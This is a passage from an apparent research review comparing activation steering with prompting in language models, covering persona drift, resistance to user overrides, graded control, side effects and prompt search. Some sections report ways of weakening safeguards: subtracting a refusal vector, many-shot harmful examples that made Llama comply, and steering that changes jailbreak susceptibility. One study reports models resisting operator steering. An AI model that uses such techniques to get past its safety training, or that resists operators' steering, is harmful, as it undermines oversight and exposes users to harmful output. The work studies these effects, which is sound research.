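If attention were spread evenly, a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ others would receive $P/(P+t)$ of it. A 50-token prompt would get 10% after 450 more tokens and 1% after 4,950. Li and colleagues plotted an attention head from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, and the prompt's share stayed almost level while the model wrote an answer, then dropped sharply at the next turn. Length alone can't explain this pattern. They suggest that text from the other speaker causes most of the drop because it introduces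 material unlike the prompt.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured the fading in the activations themselves. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and tracked the difference between the activations in the two runs, which could only come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference fell roughly as $t^{-0.55}$ to $t^{-0.7}$, where $t$ is the length of the shared text, so 20% to 28% of it remained after ten times as much text. Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions, the difference must shrink nearly in proportion to $1/t$ in the long run, but the bound is too loose to be informative at the lengths in the experiment.

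In an ordinary conversation, a prompt also influences the model indirectly, through the earlier replies it shaped. After ten formal answers, the model has ten examples of formality in its context, even if it pays little attention to the original instruction. Xiang deliberately excluded this indirect influence by using text that neither prompt had affected. The result therefore shows how a prompt's direct influence fades, and a prompt may keep more of its effect in real conversations.

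Li and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, inserting the system prompt again before later user messages, which requires no access to the model's activations. They compared it with their own method, which makes the model pay more attention to the original prompt and does require internal access. When the two reduced general knowledge by similar amounts, their method worked better early in the conversation and repeating the prompt worked better later. Repetition takes up space in the context, but this may matter little for a short instruction. Xiang's version of the attention boost also improved adherence, though it made models echo the instruction in their answers.

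The effect of a constant vector may also change during a conversation. Under Bigelow and colleagues' theory, a long conversation full of casual language might gradually outweigh a formality vector. The vector's effect could also grow, because the steered answers stay in the context and act as further examples of the behaviour. A strength that was right at the first turn could then be too high by the fiftieth.

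### Holding a persona steady

*The Assistant Axis* comes closest to testing steering in long conversations. The paper is about a chat model's default persona, the helpful assistant that developers train it to be. The researchers recorded activations while three models answered questions as themselves and in up to 275 other roles, such as editor and ghost. They subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the default persona and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The models were Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion), all larger than the models in most steering studies.

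They then had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models stayed close to their usual position on the axis during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed the model about its own nature.

This drift differs from an instruction losing its effect, because the models had no system prompt and their position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the change from one answer to the next. A model that had drifted could apparently return to its usual persona if the user asked for something practical.

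To hold the persona steady, the researchers used activation capping. They chose a minimum value $\tau$ for the activation's component along the axis $v$, and raised the component only when it fell below that value:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5, capping adds $3v$ to an activation whose component along $v$ is 2 and leaves one with a component of 7 unchanged. Plain addition would add the same vector to both. The researchers set $\tau$ near the default persona's average position on the axis, so capping also raises some activations during ordinary work. Capping helped only when applied to several layers at once, eight of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

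At the best settings, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in these two models without lowering their combined performance on four tests of ability. The researchers measured harmful answers on 1,100 pairs of a harmful question and a system prompt asking for a harmful persona. This shows that capping can resist a prompt, but not that it keeps working over a long conversation, for which the paper offers case studies. In one, Llama drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping reduced this. A user could end up in such a conversation without trying to manipulate the model. The case doesn't show how often capping would help, or whether a reminder in the prompt would have worked as well.

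No study appears to have compared steering with prompting over many turns, so the claim that steering lasts longer rests on a plausible mechanism and a few examples. Researchers could test it with a slightly modified version of Li and colleagues' procedure. They could give one copy of a model a system prompt, give another the same prompt repeated at intervals, and steer a third with a vector, making the three effects equally strong at the first turn. They could then test each copy at every turn for 50 turns or more. Some conversations should use the same fixed text for all three copies, to isolate each method's direct influence, and others should let the models write freely, as they would in use.

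### Contrary instructions

Wu argued for using steering to suppress behaviours because users can contradict an instruction but can't edit a vector. Tests of RePS on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 by Wu and colleagues support this. Their trained vectors kept suppressing concepts when users tried to override the restriction, while instructions in the prompt failed. When nobody tried to override it, the instructions suppressed the concepts better. The choice therefore depends on how much the operator expects users to resist the restriction. A writing assistant for a company's own staff may need only a prompt, but there is a stronger case for a vector in a public service that must never discuss some subject. Using both might combine their strengths.

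These tests covered particular concepts and trained vectors, but Tan and colleagues provide some evidence about difference-of-means vectors, which are more common. They built vectors under a neutral prompt, then applied them when the user's message told the model to show or avoid a behaviour. They also built vectors under an instruction to show the behaviour and applied them under an instruction to avoid it, and vice versa.

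Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually still worked under the changed one. The rank correlation between results under the two prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average after the change, particularly for Qwen. It tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although this relationship was weak. Tan and colleagues point out that this is awkward for steering, because people mostly want it for behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

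The slope in these tests measures how far the vector still moves an answer, not whether it moves the answer far enough to override the user's instruction. If an instruction lowered an answer's score by 6 and the vector raised it by 2, the slope would be clearly positive, but the score would still be 4 lower than with neither.

A better test would begin with a prompt and a vector that suppress a behaviour equally well when the user doesn't push back. Researchers would then increase the pressure, from one polite request to many turns of persistent pushback, and record when each method fails. If Bigelow and colleagues are right, the vector should eventually fail too, and their theory could predict roughly when. The test should also include harmless requests close to the forbidden subject, since a method could look dependable just by making the model refuse too much.

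### Models that recover from steering

A model can also resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models with SAE features unrelated to the task. Sometimes a model began answering off topic, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and started again correctly, even though the software was still adding the vector.

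Llama 3.3 70B recovered in this explicit way at a rate of 3.8%, and smaller models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families did so less often. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model stays on the subject after restarting simply because it has just written a few relevant words, and found that this explained only part of the effect. They also identified 26 SAE features that seem to be involved. Setting these features to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

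Explicit recovery, at 3.8%, is a much smaller problem for steering than the shifts in the wrong direction on a third of questions in Braun's tests. It would matter more if larger models recovered more often, but one 70-billion-parameter model is too little evidence for a trend. The vectors in the recovery study also worked against the user's request. A formality vector still lets the model answer the question, so the model should be less likely to start again.

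McKenzie and colleagues point out that the same resistance could protect a model against tampering with its activations and also interfere with operators who steer it for good reasons. The model can't distinguish the two cases. Researchers could measure how much this affects ordinary steering by applying vectors that operators would use, such as formality or caution, while models of several sizes write long answers. They would need to score each part of an answer separately, because a model could also return to its usual style gradually, without writing that something was wrong.

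## Does steering give finer control than prompting?

An operator can adjust steering strength in small steps, such as from 2 to 2.1, while no instruction reliably makes an answer 5% more formal. These small steps are useful only if they produce similarly small changes in behaviour, and often the behaviour hardly changes over one range of strengths and then changes suddenly over another. Fine control also means being able to target a specific behaviour, avoid changing others and act at the right point in the text.

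### How behaviour responds to strength

Bigelow and colleagues, whose theory treats the examples in a prompt as evidence and a steering vector as a change to the model's prior, predict the shape of the response. Let $P$ be the probability that the model answers in line with a concept. The odds are $P/(1-P)$, and each unit of steering strength should add the same amount to their logarithm:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = b + a\alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + a\alpha)}}$$

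Here $b$ is the log-odds without steering and $a$ is the vector's effect per unit of strength. Suppose a model rarely answers formally, with $b = -6$, and a formality vector has $a = 3$:

| Strength | Log-odds | Probability of a formal answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 81.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 99.8% |

The log-odds rise evenly with steering strength, but most of the increase in probability comes between strengths 1 and 3. Raising the strength from 0 to 1 adds less than 5 percentage points, from 1 to 3 adds about 91, and from 3 to 4 adds less than 5. Someone who tried only strengths 1 and 3 might conclude that the vector works like an on/off switch.

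Bigelow and colleagues tested the theory by asking the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement. One of the two answers fits a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They steered with difference-of-means vectors and put up to 128 examples in the prompt. In Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), the response followed the S-shaped curve between strengths −3 and 3 for the three harmful personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilist ones. It was close to a straight line between −1 and 1. The researchers also fitted the curve with some strengths left out, and its predictions at those strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The pattern broke down at more extreme strengths, and steering had no clear effect in one other model, Phi-4-mini.

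The response also depends on the prompt. With $N$ examples of the behaviour in the context, the full formula is

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{q}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much the examples count, and $q$ is below 1 because each new example adds less than the one before. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.5, the model in the table needs 36 examples to reach 50% without steering, but only 9 at strength 1. Conversely, strength 1 raises the probability to just 4.7% in an empty conversation, while in one that already contains nine formal answers it brings the probability to 50%. An operator who sets the strength on short test prompts may therefore get a very different effect in real use.

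According to this theory, adding examples to a prompt also produces an S-shaped response, so prompting doesn't give uniform control either. It can also be adjusted only by whole examples.

A probability of 50% is also ambiguous for an operator who wants moderately formal answers, since it could mean that half the answers are fully formal or that every answer is moderately formal. Bigelow and colleagues tested only either-or concepts, for which only the first meaning is possible. They also fitted their curve to averages over many questions, so it doesn't show the individual questions on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

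### Why too much strength makes text repetitive

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied what happens to individual tokens. They analysed a simplified language model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens and nothing happens between the steered activation and the output. It follows from their assumptions that steering with a difference of means changes the probability of token $z$ to

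$$P_\alpha(z) \;\propto\; P_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

where $P_0(z)$ is its probability without steering. $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability after texts with the concept, minus its average after texts without it. Suppose a reply can begin with "Hey" ($M = 0$), "Hello" ($M = 2$) or "Greetings" ($M = 3$), and the last two count as formal:

| Strength | "Hey" | "Hello" | "Greetings" | Formal, total |
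|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 37.7% | 11.4% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 49.9% | 41.0% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 30.7% | 68.5% | 99.2% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 14.1% | 85.8% | over 99.9% |

As strength increases, the total probability of formal words keeps rising, but "Hello" becomes more likely and then less likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most tokens in their model follow this pattern, and that tokens outside the concept peak before those inside it. Only the tokens most typical of the concept keep becoming more likely. In the example, raising the strength above 2 hardly makes the reply more formal and mostly replaces "Hello" with "Greetings". If this happens at every token, it could produce the repetitive text that people see when they steer too hard.

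The theory therefore predicts a "sweet spot", a strength at which the model favours the concept but still has several words to choose from. It also predicts that the peaks come at different strengths in different contexts, so no fixed strength is ideal for every request. The assumptions are crude, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words, but tests on eleven language models supported the predictions.

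The same strength setting can also have different effects at different layers. In one 2-billion-parameter model tested in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), activations were about 75 units long at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. Because the strength setting scaled with that length, the same setting produced a change about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the text became incoherent.

Some effects of steering change more smoothly with strength. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on commonsense and arithmetic questions improved gradually as the steering strength rose from 0, and had begun to fall by 0.5. But accuracy is an average over many questions, so it can change smoothly even if each answer flips suddenly, as long as different answers flip at different strengths.

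### A test with thirteen degrees of storm

The most direct comparison of graded control comes from an art installation. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) had the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 write an endless story in the manner of Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. They wanted the storm to rise and fall as it does in the book, so an artist on the team rated each of the novella's 529 paragraphs from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane), and these ratings became the targets for the model's passages.

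For the prompting version, the researchers told the model the target force at every step and described the sea at that force. For steering, they took the difference between the average activations for the calmest and stormiest paragraphs. They tried it at many layers and strengths, and kept eight combinations that gave evenly spaced levels of storm. In "static" steering, the software used whichever combination had come closest to the target in those trials. In "adaptive" steering, it generated a passage with each combination and kept the one closest to the target. A probe, trained on the artist's ratings, scored the passages from the model's activations. The average errors below are on the 0–12 scale:

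| Method | Correlation with target | Average error | Degenerate passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.36 | 3.0 | 44% |
| Static steering | 0.80 | 1.4 | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 0.96 | 0.6 | 58% |

In one stretch, the targets were 3, 6, 8, 9 and 12. The prompted passages scored 9.6, 11.0, 7.1, 8.9 and 8.4, so the model wrote about rough weather regardless of the force specified in the prompt. The adaptive passages scored 3.0, 6.2, 8.0, 9.1 and 12.0.

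Wei and colleagues point out that the adaptive score is circular because the same probe chose the passages and graded them. They therefore had the artist rate shuffled passages, and these ratings correlated with the target at 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting. This is good evidence that steering gave finer control in this model.

The comparison still gave steering an advantage. Wei and colleagues chose the steering settings by measuring what each one produced, but did not adjust the prompts this way. If asking for "force 3" reliably produces a force 9 passage, an operator can learn to ask for a lower number. Adaptive steering also used the best of eight passages, while prompting used only one. A larger model would probably also follow the thirteen descriptions better.

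The steered text also broke down more often. The judge labeled passages "degenerate" if they wandered from the story, became incoherent or slipped into the voice of a chat assistant, and 50% of passages got this label even without any control. When the researchers rejected degenerate candidates before choosing among the rest, such passages became two to three times rarer in runs with the longest context. But the correlation with the target fell from 0.96 to 0.79, because some of the precision had come from accepting degenerate passages.

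Researchers could test whether steering generally controls degree better than prompting by choosing several properties that people can rate on a scale, such as formality, optimism and reading difficulty. They would measure the results of a dozen prompts and a dozen steering strengths, then use those measurements to try to produce new target levels of each property. People would rate each answer individually, since an average of "moderately formal" could come from a mixture of very formal and very casual answers. The test would be most useful on current large models, because Wei and colleagues tested a small one.

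### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt showed in November 2026 that a higher strength can produce a different behaviour, whereas in the examples so far it has produced more of the same one, at least until the text breaks down. Hewitt trained a single vector $v$ together with four strengths, so that adding $\alpha_1 v$ steered the model towards one task, $\alpha_2 v$ towards another, and so on. One task was to write with negative sentiment. Each strength steered the model towards its own task and not the other three.

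In another experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. This shows that adding vectors doesn't always combine the concepts they stand for.

Ordinary parts of a neural network are capable of this. Let $x$ be how far an activation lies along $v$, and suppose a later layer combines three simple neurons into

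$$r(x) = \max(0,\, x-1) - 2\max(0,\, x-2) + \max(0,\, x-3)$$

This response is 0 when $x$ is 1, 1 when $x$ is 2, and 0 again when $x$ is 3 or more. Anything that depends on $r$ would happen at strength 2 but not at strength 1 or 3. Groups of neurons with other thresholds could respond at other strengths. Gradient descent can search, without changing any weights, for a direction along which the existing neurons happen to respond in a useful pattern.

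Hewitt says nobody has shown that a difference of means or an SAE feature is more natural than the vectors in these counterexamples. This is a reply to the objection that Hewitt built unnatural vectors on purpose and that the other kinds would behave better. Hewitt invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" formally and explain why the definition excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

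The reply is a good answer to the claim that directions in general stand for concepts. But an operator needs to know how often an ordinary vector changes meaning as the strength rises, and Hewitt's experiments show only that such vectors exist when someone trains for them. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that vectors pointing in quite different directions can have nearly the same effect on a trait, which leaves a lot of room for training to produce one with a second effect. A difference of means is computed without searching for effects, so it has no second behaviour trained into it, but nobody has checked whether it has one anyway. RePS should be safer within the strengths its training covers, because the training varies the strength at random and rewards the same behaviour throughout.

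Hewitt objects to assuming that directions behave linearly without testing them, but doesn't deny that some do in some contexts. A simple test would be to apply a few hundred ordinary vectors, each at closely spaced strengths, and score the answers for many behaviours besides the intended one. Researchers could also test sums of two vectors, such as formality and brevity. If new behaviours rarely appeared before the text became incoherent, operators could treat strength as a measure of intensity and Hewitt's vectors as special cases. Until then, operators should test each vector at the exact strength and in the exact combination they plan to use.

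### From a broad aim to exact words

Steering and prompting are easier to compare on how specific a target can be, because Xu and colleagues built a test for this called SteerEval. It covers personality, sentiment and features of language at the three levels described earlier. In the sentiment group, for example, high enthusiasm is a target at the level of what to express, a celebratory emphasis at the level of how to express it, and "hooray" at the level of the exact word. Each level has eight targets per group, with 70 pairs of answers for building vectors and 30 questions for testing. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, scores answers from 0 to 4 on the same three qualities as in *AXBENCH*, and the overall score is again their harmonic mean.

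The averages over the three groups on Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) are:

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

These averages come from the detailed results. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues give somewhat lower figures for steering. Between the broadest and narrowest levels, the difference of means falls from 2.76 to 0.07 and RePS falls from 2.94 to 1.72. In both sets of figures, prompting stays near 3 at every level, while the difference of means is as good as a prompt for a broad aim but no better than doing nothing for an exact phrase. RePS did worse on the other two models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion),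 where it averaged about 1 for exact words.

At the broadest level, steering can outperform prompting, but much of its lead seems to come from having examples. In seven of the nine tests (three groups on three models), the difference of means or RePS scored higher than a prompt without examples. Xu and colleagues built the vectors from 70 pairs of example answers, which that prompt didn't have. When the prompt included just three of those pairs, steering scored higher in two of the nine tests and tied in one.

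Prompting has an advantage with exact words because the instruction can contain them. A vector has to make "hooray" likely only at one suitable point in the answer, but it applies the same push throughout. Xu and colleagues found that when they raised the strength, answers often still lacked the required words even after their general quality had fallen. The difference of means may also carry very little information about one word in a long answer.

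Steering can in principle control exact words. At the last layer, adding a multiple of a word's own output vector directly raises that word's score. The operator would have to add it at just one point in the output, and choosing that point is much harder than typing the word into a prompt. SteerEval tested no methods that vary their strength from token to token, so it shows the limits of constant vectors rather than of steering as a whole. It also covers only single requests with one target at a time.

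The name of a steering target can hide the fact that the target is too broad. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) made vectors in nine ways and applied the same vectors while four open-weight models answered questionnaires about their attitude to risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. What the models reported about themselves and what they did depended on largely separate directions. An operator who tests a "caution" vector only with questions might therefore get a model that describes itself as careful but takes as many risks as before.

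An operator can, in principle, steer what a model does without changing how it describes itself, which would be hard to request in a prompt. Because the two can change separately, a test of steering has to match the intended use. The next version of a test like SteerEval should include targets of this kind and give prompts and vectors the same examples. If prompting still led at the narrow levels, the argument that steering is more precise would depend on targets that are hard to put into words.

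### Side effects on accuracy and safety

Precise control also means leaving the rest of the text's content unchanged. Summaries are useful for testing this because they can be checked against the source text for changed facts. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tests steering on summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. It covers thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, a much wider range than in most comparisons. For topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, it compares difference-of-means vectors, each built from 100 pairs of texts, with sentences added to the prompt, such as a request for simple language.

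Steering controlled topic, sentiment and readability on all three kinds of text. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, it generally had a stronger effect than prompting. With a neutral prompt, the average sentiment of its news summaries was −0.08. A prompt that asked for optimism raised this to 0.27, while a sentiment vector used with the neutral prompt raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Prompting was better at making this model's summaries more complex. Both methods worked better on larger models, but prompting improved more, and the two were about equally strong there.

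An operator can't expect the same steering strength to have comparable effects on different properties. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, sentiment rose steadily with strength. Topic hardly changed at strengths between −1 and 1 and changed noticeably beyond that, but the effect shrank at strength 5 as the text broke down. Toxicity, which safety training suppresses, stayed near zero until the strength reached about 2, by which point the text was already poor.

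The vectors mostly didn't change the other measured properties. However, steering Qwen (32 billion parameters) towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative, while steering it towards negative sentiment didn't make them toxic.

Braun and colleagues found that accuracy declined before fluency did. At steering strengths above 2, the models began to invent facts that suited the steered property, so a summary could become more cheerful by reporting good news that wasn't in the article. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the property. The models invented facts more often when steered for sentiment than for readability, which can change while the content stays the same. Larger models could be steered more strongly before either problem appeared. Prompting had almost no effect on quality.

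A reader would notice the repetition at once but could easily miss the invented facts. The fluency and relevance scores used in *AXBENCH* and SteerEval might not reflect them either, so a strong effect is less valuable in tasks where the answer must be true to a source.

Combining a prompt with a vector avoided much of the problem. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move average sentiment to roughly 0.5, but with a matching prompt a strength of 0.5 was enough. The benefit shrank at higher strengths, so here too steering worked best as a light addition to a prompt.

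Steering can change how safe a model is even when it targets an unrelated behaviour. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors made by Contrastive Activation Addition on models of several families and sizes. Depending on the behaviour targeted, steering made the models considerably easier or harder to jailbreak. Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the vectors and the part of activation space that models use for refusal. The operator may not notice the change, because the steered behaviour looks as intended and the model still answers ordinary requests normally.

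Someone who deploys a steering vector should therefore repeat the model's safety tests with the vector applied. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* also recommends two quick checks on general ability: small versions of standard benchmarks, and perplexity on high-quality text, which measures how badly the model predicts it. Prompts can have side effects too, and a persona in a system prompt might also affect refusal. A fair comparison would use a prompt and a vector that change the intended behaviour by the same amount, then count false statements, wrong answers and changes in refusal for each. Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison on the two Gemma 2 models. Repeating it on larger models, with checks against source texts, would show whether their better tolerance of steering, which Braun and colleagues observed, is enough to remove prompting's advantage.

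### Choosing the token and the moment

Constant steering steers at every token, even where the behaviour is already present. Several newer methods steer only where it seems necessary. PSR, from Heyman and Vandeputte, learns how strongly to steer at each token, and others use simpler rules.

One rule in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) sets a boundary at a value $m$ along the steering direction, with wanted behaviour above it. If a token's activation has a component $\rho$ below $m$, the method adds $2\alpha(m - \rho)$ along the direction. Otherwise it adds nothing. With $m = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the method moves a token at −2 up by 3, exactly to the boundary, and a token at 0.8 up by only 0.2. It leaves a token at 2 unchanged.

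Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, looked at the choice of tokens separately from the strength of the push. They gave every method the same vector, the same strength and the same budget, meaning the share of tokens it could steer. The simpler of their two methods steers the tokens whose activations are furthest from the wanted behaviour. The other also takes account of how the text has been going. It measures the shortfall $e_t$ at each token, keeps a running average $\bar{e}_t$ of recent shortfalls, and steers the token with probability

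$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p\, e_t + \kappa_i\, \bar{e}_t$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. Suppose $p_0$ is 0.2, $\kappa_p$ is 0.1 and $\kappa_i$ is 0.3, and the current token has a shortfall of 1. If the text has mostly been on target and the running average is 0.5, the probability of steering is 0.45. After a long drift, with a running average of 1, it is 0.6. A single casual word in a formal answer therefore attracts less steering than a casual paragraph.

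On two models and three behaviours, both methods changed the behaviour more than other ways of using the same budget and preserved fluency best. The version with a memory did best when the budget was small. Eshraghi and colleagues compared steering methods only with one another, so their results show that timing matters to steering, but not that steering controls the timing of a behaviour better than prompting does.

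*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes a way to learn when to steer. The method works with many existing vectors, and it reduced toxic text with less loss of ability than three earlier conditional methods. *GAPS* (2026) decides separately whether to steer each entry of a token's activation. It changes an entry only if that entry distinguishes wanted from unwanted text and its current value looks more like values from unwanted text.

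Steering that depends on context can be built into a model's weights, so it runs without special software. In 2026, people asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics. Astra found that the small model often got stuck in loops and edited the small model's weights to prevent this. In *A Closer Look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed that the edit is equivalent to pushing activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations. They improved the result further by training the part that sets the strength.

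A prompt can control when a model changes style by describing when it should. For example, a capable model told to "write the narration formally, but let the characters use slang" can recognise dialogue without help. To do the same with steering, the operator needs a signal in the activations that marks dialogue, or software that tracks quotation marks. The case for steering is stronger when the right moment can be detected in the activations but is hard to describe, such as when a model is about to start repeating itself.

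Researchers could test control over timing by having a model write a story with formal narration and slang dialogue. They could compare a prompt, a constant vector and a vector that acts only inside the dialogue, and measure how cleanly the style switches under each. A script can find the boundaries between narration and dialogue, and people can rate each part. A second task should require a change at a point that can be detected in the activations before it shows in the text. If a prompt did as well as steering on both tasks, there would be little reason to control timing from inside the model.

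## Can the effect of steering be had with less access?

Someone who can only type text would need a prompt that has the same effect as the steering vector. In April 2026, Mishra and colleagues proved that a prompt almost never puts a model into exactly the same internal state as steering. Four months later, a student at ETH Zurich found short pieces of text that made small models answer in German about as reliably as a vector did. Both results can be true because different internal states can lead to the same behaviour. Other researchers have kept some access to the model but looked for ways to need less.

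### Why no prompt matches a steered activation exactly

The proof starts from the fact that a model can accept only finitely many prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a chosen layer and token position. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore isolated points, and no prompt produces any other point in activation space.

Adding a vector moves an activation away from its point. If the vector is random, the chance of landing exactly on another prompt's point is zero, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 0.5. A difference of means isn't random, though. It depends on the same weights as the activations, and some hidden regularity might carry steered activations onto other prompts' points. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance

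$$g(\Theta) = \big\| r'(\Theta) - \big(r(\Theta) + v(\Theta)\big) \big\|^2$$

where $\Theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $r + v$ is the steered activation and $r'$ is the activation from some other prompt. The two match only if $g$ is zero.

If a transformer's components are smooth enough, $g$ is a real-analytic function, meaning a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $x^2 + y^2 - 1$ is zero only on a circle, which has no area, so a random point in the plane almost surely misses it. To rule out the first case, the researchers construct, for any pair of prompts, a set of weights for which $g$ isn't zero. Developers start training from random weights, which therefore almost surely miss the zeros of $g$. The researchers extend the result to trained models using earlier work by Nikolaou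 and colleagues, who showed that training for a finite number of steps doesn't make different prompts' activations coincide.

Someone could still deliberately match an activation that a prompt produces, by subtracting a different prompt's activation from it and using the difference as the steering vector. Another theorem shows that even if the activations match at one token, they almost surely differ at the next.

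Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems treat activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. An activation in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 entries, so at 16 bits per entry there are $2^{32{,}768}$ possible activations. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more prompts of 2,000 tokens than that, so some of them must share an activation at their last token. On a real computer, the counting argument therefore no longer rules out a prompt that reaches a particular steered activation, though it doesn't show that one exists. Mishra and colleagues also tested a model with heavily rounded weights and still found no match.

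### Searching for a match anyway

The tests used three small models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) and Gemma 3 (1 billion). The researchers steered them either by subtracting a refusal vector or by adding a vector for an evil persona, with ten prompts for each method.

Researchers have searched for text that would reproduce a given set of activations. They ran every token in the vocabulary through the model at the first position, kept the one whose activation matched, and moved on to the second position. This recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and model. When the researchers instead chose the token with the nearest activation at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model gave its usual unsteered answer to it. The search considers only prompts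 of the same length that match from the first token onwards, so it would miss a longer prompt that led to a similar state just before the answer.

In the other search, which allowed longer prompts, the researchers put up to 64 examples of harmful questions with compliant answers before a new harmful question. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often complied, as it did when steered, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. Some of that distance is probably unrelated to refusal, because thousands of extra tokens change activations in many ways. The experiment still shows that a prompt and a vector can produce similar behaviour through different activations, which the theorem allows.

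Mishra and colleagues do not settle whether a prompt can produce an activation close to a steered one, which is a more useful question for an operator than whether a prompt can match it exactly.

### A suffix that makes models answer in German

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, searched for text that has nearly the same effect on activations as a vector. The vector was a difference of means between German and English versions of the same questions and answers. Akar added it at the markers that chat software inserts between a user's message and the model's reply, because these are the same in every conversation. The activations at those markers, in four layers, became the target $t$. The task was then to find a suffix $s$, a piece of text to put after the question $x$, that makes this sum as small as possible:

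$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{l} \sum_{p} \big\| a_{l,p}(x, s) - t_{l,p} \big\|^2$$

Here $a_{l,p}$ is the activation at layer $l$ and marker $p$ with the suffix in place and no steering. The search began with a suffix of 20 tokens, all "x". At each of 250 steps, it used gradients to pick promising replacement tokens, tried 512 suffixes that each changed one token, and kept the best.

Akar first searched for a separate suffix for each of 30 English questions. With these suffixes, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) answered 86.7% of the questions in German, and Qwen3 (1.7 billion) answered 96.7%. Adding the vector at the markers gave 90% on Gemma, one more answer than the suffixes did. A similar search for text that would make the reply begin with a German sentence did worse, at 36.7% on Gemma and 83.3% on Qwen, though Akar tried only one sentence.

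A suffix for one question isn't much use, so Akar also looked for a single suffix that worked on 20 questions at once. The table shows how often it produced German on 30 new questions, and on the original 20 when Akar gave the same text to other models:

| Suffix found on | New questions, same model | Original questions, other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 73.3% | Gemma 1.1 (2 billion) 65%, Gemma 2 (9 billion) 5% |
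| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 80.0% | Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) 95%, Qwen3 (4 billion) 60% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 96.7% | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) 95% |

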